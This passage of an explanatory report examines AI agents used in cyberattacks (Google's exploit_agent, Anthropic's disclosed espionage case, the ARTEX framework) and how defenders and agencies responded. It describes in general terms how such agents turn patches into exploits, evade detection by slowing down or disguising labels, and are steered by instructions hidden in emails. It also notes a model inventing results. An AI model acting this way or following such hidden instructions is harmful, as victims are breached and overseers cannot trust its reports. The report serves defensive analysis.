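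A headline calling this the first autonomous AI cyberattack is therefore wrong if "cyberattack" includes unintended break-ins. The comparison does not contradict the narrower claim that this was the first deliberate attack of this kind that Google had seen.

Software had run attacks without people long before LLMs. In January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called SQL Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, so this too was an n-day attack. But Slammer had only the one exploit its author had written in advance, which didn't work on patched computers or against other flaws, while exploit_agent's models could read the next patch and draft a new exploit.

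Automatic exploit writing is not new either. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems found flaws in each other's software, wrote exploits and repaired their own programs without human help. David Brumley, who was lead author on the 2008 paper about generating exploits from patches, co-founded the company that built the winning system. The contest ran on an isolated network and used software written for it. If Google is right about exploit_agent, an attacker has now automated finding flaws, writing exploits and launching them against ordinary websites, using LLMs not built for the purpose.

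### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report within days, mostly because it contained no **indicators of compromise**. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A hospital, for example, needs them to search its own records and check whether it was a victim.

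Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that a specialist who writes as djnn asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk. It also notes that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on another group with suspected links to China that used LLMs.

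Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but she wanted to know how often people had to intervene, where the model had hallucinated, and which tasks AI had really accelerated. Anthropic's report answers the first two questions only in general terms.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, because the recipients can protect their own systems and customers. But it doesn't help small organisations outside those agreements, and it leaves everyone else unable to check Anthropic's account.

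Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open models. His explanation also has to account for Anthropic's embarrassing admissions that spies had used its product to break into organisations and that the product had invented results.

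Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It wrote that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers made it "crucial for cyber defense", and it encouraged security teams to experiment with AI. That advice may be sound even though it also benefits Anthropic's business. The commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the attack was invented or exaggerated.

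The sceptics could point to an earlier example. In a 2024 post, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, said that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan noticed that the model had apparently hallucinated both the flaw in Clinton's example and the patch for it. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. The episode is better evidence of how Anthropic presented its work in 2024 than of what models can do now, since OpenAI's agent used a real zero-day in July 2026.

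Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Her doubt is about who the attackers were and what they wanted. Anthropic could be wrong about both and still be right about how much work Claude did.

### The quieter response to Google

Google's November 2026 report has attracted little comparable criticism. Craig Costello, the outside expert quoted at most length, described the findings cautiously but did not dispute them. The main reservations in the coverage are about missing information. Matthews notes, for example, that Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded.

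Yet many of the objections to Anthropic's report also apply to Google's. According to an SC Media article on claims of AI-run espionage, the security community usually expects the disclosure of a major incident to include technical indicators, third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies. The press accounts of exploit_agent mention a picture of the translated Russian comments and an excerpt of the framework at work, but no victim or government that has confirmed the attacks. Mandiant's name is on the report, but Google owns Mandiant, so this is not outside confirmation.

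Google has a commercial interest too. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), the shorter statement Google issued with the report, promotes one of the company's security products. Google's record counts slightly in its favour, because in September it could have claimed full autonomy to get a dramatic headline, but it told readers what it had not seen. In November it also included unflattering details about the new tools, such as failed exploits and easily spotted traces.

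The response may also have been muted because so much had changed in a year. In November 2025 it was still reasonable to doubt that AI could run most of a real attack. By November 2026 Hugging Face had published its timeline, GreyNoise had reconstructed the PaperCut campaign, and CrowdStrike had reported espionage with ARTEX. Those cases make Google's account more plausible, but they don't show what happened on the exploit_agent server. None of the accounts mentions a researcher outside Google who has examined the server.

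## What defenders and governments did in response

Google closed attackers' accounts, published advice and promoted a product that uses AI to repair flaws. American and British agencies issued warnings in November and December 2026, mainly about ARTEX and similar frameworks rather than exploit_agent.

### Google's own measures

Google closes accounts that it links to attacks. It also uses classifiers, which are programs that check text for signs of misuse, and builds protections into Gemini itself. In February 2026, Google wrote that it had strengthened both the model and its security controls against misuse (Google, 2026).

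A request to test a website for vulnerabilities can read the same whether or not the owner has agreed to the test, which makes unauthorized requests hard for a classifier to detect. Blocking every such request would also stop defenders from testing their own sites.

Many attackers don't use Gemini. The FBI wrote that attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which had no observable safeguards when the operator presented the job as penetration testing. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) also reports Amazon's finding that some groups used stolen keys to pay for agents that looked for more keys. Closing one account would barely slow such a group. Whether exploit_agent used Gemini is not publicly known, so Google may have had no account to close.

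Eight people from GTIG and Mandiant, including two who also wrote the exploit_agent report, wrote Google's October guide to defending against "machine-speed intrusions". The guide is free and includes a link for contacting Mandiant's paid consultants. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later recommended the guide to defenders, while stating that it does not endorse any company it links to.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists the standard measures for hardening, which means closing off openings before anyone attacks. Organisations should make fewer systems reachable from the internet, install patches promptly, use sign-in methods that a fake website can't capture, give each account only the permissions it needs, and put barriers between parts of the network. An attacker might still use an exploit to take control of a newspaper's web server,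 but the barriers would stop them from reaching the subscriber list from there.

### What AI Threat Defense is meant to do

Google also sells a product, AI Threat Defense, for the problem it reported. According to the description Mancini quotes, it combines frontier models including Gemini, technology from Google's cloud security business Wiz for deciding which flaws matter most, an automatic repair tool called CodeMender, and the knowledge of Mandiant's investigators.

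The description doesn't cover how the parts work together, but models probably look for flaws in a customer's systems, then Wiz ranks them and CodeMender writes the repairs. Ranking matters because a search can find more flaws than anyone has time to fix. If a shop has 400 suspected flaws, one on the checkout page is more urgent than 300 in a test program that only two employees can reach.

An earlier Google tracker paired CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs source code, with Big Sleep, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025. It traces a flaw to its cause, changes the code and runs tests to check that the program still works. Another model compares the old and new versions to catch unintended changes. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and people reviewed every fix before submitting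 it. The figure doesn't show how many drafts the reviewers rejected.

DARPA's more recent AI Cyber Challenge gives a better idea of the success rate. In its final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws already in the software and supplied patches for 11. An average task took about 45 minutes and cost about $152. Models have improved a great deal since, so today's systems would probably do better.

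Writing patches faster does little against exploit_agent, which attacked flaws that already had a patch. A new patch would not help a French website owner who had not installed the existing one. Automated repair could help such attackers at first, because they can find a flaw by comparing the software before and after each published fix. It helps more with zero-days, if defenders find and repair the flaw before any attacker knows of it, and with a company's in-house software, which it can repair without publishing anything.

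### Why unattended agents are easy to notice

Unlike a careful human intruder, who tries to look like an ordinary employee, the AI frameworks try many paths quickly. According to CrowdStrike, ARTEX can issue commands more than 35 times as fast as a person typing.

Much of this activity has no innocent explanation. In its November warning, the FBI described two things ARTEX did that a payroll clerk, for example, would never need to do. It sent more than 500 requests to guess the names of a website's hidden folders. In another step, it listed over 110,000 entries, such as users and computers, in a network's central directory.

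The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) adds other signs, including rapid changes to failed requests, immediate use of newly found credentials, and new accounts that appear within seconds. Some attackers left the word "artex" in the label a program uses to identify itself to websites.

An alarm helps only if someone or something acts on it in time, and some ARTEX intrusions gained administrator privileges in under three hours. Software can respond sooner than people. The FBI noted that security software on the machines blocked ARTEX agents when they tried to reach the servers that control a whole Windows network.

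exploit_agent may have been quieter than these frameworks. It compared versions of publicly available software, which it could do without contacting any victim. If the resulting exploit worked on the first attempt, the website might have received only a few unusual requests. Failed exploits and a search for unpatched sites would have made more noise. Otto writes that the tools in Google's report "trade stealth for speed", but he doesn't give separate evidence for exploit_agent.

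Even the noisier tools may become harder to detect. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that future frameworks might be designed with stealth as a priority. Matthews reports that Google also expects detection to get harder. Attackers can already change the labels their tools send, and the FBI has seen labels with reassuring words such as "authorized". ARTEX agents have listed which of a victim's computers lacked CrowdStrike's security software.

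The simplest way for an agent to become harder to detect is to slow down. If it spread 500 requests over five days, it would send one about every 14 minutes, which could easily go unnoticed in a busy website's normal traffic. Software can easily wait, but the delay gives the owner five more days to install the patch. An attacker who wants to exploit a newly patched flaw within hours can't wait that long.

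### Whether defenders need agents too

Attackers mostly exploit known flaws, but faster and on a larger scale, so GTIG's John Hultquist argues that people working by hand will not keep up. In a Google statement quoted by Mancini, he said "we will have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind.

Others support his description of the attacks. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the framework to speed up work they already did, including the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon. CISA wrote that such frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

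On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said the frameworks searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. It wrote that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

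Hultquist and the NCSC agree on what is happening and why speed matters. But Hultquist wants defenders to use AI agents for work that people do by hand, while the NCSC puts security basics first.

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official and co-author of its November statement, had explained his doubts about automated defence in September. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

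An AI agent's mistakes can hurt a defender more than an attacker. If a hospital's defensive agent crashes the appointment system, the hospital has caused the damage it was trying to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes it has lost only one victim among many. The hospital's security team also needs permission from the people who run the system, which an attacker doesn't need.

Whether Hultquist's conclusion follows depends on why known flaws stay unfixed. If the hospital has too few staff to read hundreds of advisories, an agent could do much of that work. But an agent would need the same approval as a person if managers refuse to take the appointment system offline for an hour. Hultquist's employer sells the agents, though he may still be right about delays caused by short staffing.

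Chismon doesn't reject defensive agents. *One does not simply defend agentically*, his September post for the NCSC, says in its summary that defenders can do much to realise the agents' potential.

"Nearly everything" covers only the attacks the NCSC had seen, and the agency would be less likely to notice an intruder who got past good defences. Good practice has also become harder to achieve. The agency pointed out that an agent can find within minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, so an organisation that protects 99 of its 100 systems may now be breached through the last one.

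The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published a week later on 1 December, sounded more urgent. In it, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the government's AI Security Institute, although the test contained no planted flaw. This is consistent with the November statement, which described what attackers had done so far, but it suggests that the statement's reassurance could quickly become outdated.

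### The FBI's warnings of 13 November and 5 December

The FBI first warned about ARTEX on Friday 13 November, three days before Google reported exploit_agent, so the warning can't have been a response to that report. Late coverage can make it look like one, because ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) appeared on 17 November, when other outlets were covering Google's findings.

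Copies of the warning also differ on the ConnectWise attack. The FBI's document reads "enabled access", while a copy in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dated 19 November, reads "attempted sign-ins". The FBI may have revised its wording, which would explain why The Jerusalem Post also wrote of sign-in attempts.

On 5 December the FBI updated its advice, calling ARTEX one example of a broader shift. It wrote that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It listed about 100 internet addresses linked to attacks, but advised organisations to check them before blocking any, because cloud companies may since have reassigned some to harmless customers.

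The December title uses "super intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order told agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The term doesn't mean that the attackers had AI more capable than any human. Skinner also reports that the FBI named no victims or attackers and announced no arrests.

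Between those two warnings, CISA said it had responded to many incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel promoted a six-step programme called Countershift the next day, partly to get victims to report attacks sooner.

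| Date | Issued by | Main subject | Relation to Google's November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | FBI | ARTEX | Published three days earlier |
| 24 November | NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* | Attacks with AI frameworks | Names ARTEX and five others, but not exploit_agent |
| 30 November | CISA | Attacks with AI frameworks | Links to Google's October guide, but not to the November report |
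| 5 December | FBI | ARTEX and wider AI-enabled campaigns | Describes ARTEX in detail, but not exploit_agent |

CISA's list of frameworks includes ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, which Google had also reported attackers using. CISA may have drawn on Google's work, or both may have investigated the same attacks. In either case, CISA's list would not confirm what Google reported about exploit_agent.

### Automatic containment

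In December the FBI recommended that organisations let software take the most urgent steps automatically, such as cancelling stolen credentials and disconnecting affected computers from the network, and have staff review the decisions afterwards. CISA gives people a larger role, advising organisations to choose in advance who may carry out containment steps they have already approved and tested.

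The FBI's approach is faster, but false alarms do more harm. Cutting off a laptop by mistake loses one person an hour's work, while cutting off a hospital's pharmacy system may leave patients waiting for their medicine. An attacker who learned what triggers the response could also set it off deliberately. A sensible compromise would be to isolate laptops automatically and keep a person on call for the few systems an organisation can't do without.

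None of this requires an AI agent, because a fixed rule can disable any account that, for example, lists 100,000 directory entries in a minute. Attackers can hide instructions to an AI tool in an email or invoice, so the FBI also advises requiring human approval before any internal system that reads untrusted material changes records or settings. That risk is a reason to be careful with defensive agents, because the traffic they examine includes whatever the attackers sent.

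### The cost of patching faster

Organisations patch far more slowly than the fastest attackers work. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the known vulnerabilities it examined in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, during the year. The median repair took 32 days. Attackers began the mass campaign against PaperCut less than five days after the first patch.

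The number of patches is also growing. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said on 3 November that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in everything from servers to televisions, had received more than a thousand fixes in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The kernel's developers count almost any bug that might affect security, so most of these fixes are not urgent, but someone has to identify the ones that are.

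The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* had already told organisations to get ready for patches that would address "decades of technical debt", the accumulated shortcuts and neglected repairs in old software.

Installing every update immediately is also risky, because an update can break something that used to work. Officials blamed maintenance and patching for several of the American outages in November. PaperCut reasonably skipped its usual tests during an attack, but doing so routinely would be unwise.

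Suppose a hospital installs 1,000 updates a year, and one in 200 would cause a breakdown if installed untested. Installing them all without testing would cause five breakdowns a year. If attackers exploit about 1% of vulnerabilities, as VulnCheck found for 2025, and each update fixes one vulnerability, only about ten of the updates are urgent. Suppose the hospital could pick out 100 updates that included those ten, install them immediately without testing, and test the rest. It would then expect one breakdown every two years from untested updates.

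Picking the right 100 is the difficult part, and systems like exploit_agent could make it harder. If attackers can try to turn every patch into an exploit with little effort, they may end up using more than 1% of flaws. The FBI also warns that AI-enabled attacks combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system, so defenders who fix flaws in order of severity can miss the route an attacker would take. It recommends starting with whatever lies on a direct path to important systems and data.

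Installing an update in stages reduces the risk of a widespread failure without a long delay. An organisation with 1,000 computers could update 20 of them, wait a few hours and continue if they still work. For a small website, automatic updates and a recent backup are probably enough. The site may occasionally break and need restoring, but its owner no longer has to spot each new patch before an attacker's software detects it. The known victims of exploit_agent seem to have been roughly this kind of site, so automatic updates might have protected many of them.

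Some equipment can't follow that schedule. If a hospital scanner runs Linux, the hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to test the kernel fix and release its own update. A factory may be able to restart its control computers only during a planned shutdown, and old products may never receive a patch.

In such cases, CISA advises removing the equipment or adding other protection. The hospital could block the scanner from the internet and let it communicate only with the computers that store its images. The flaw would remain, but an attacker would first need to get into one of those computers. KBY Technologies reports that on 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Exposing less makes fast patching easier, because a hospital with ten systems on the internet has far fewer urgent updates to install than one with 200.
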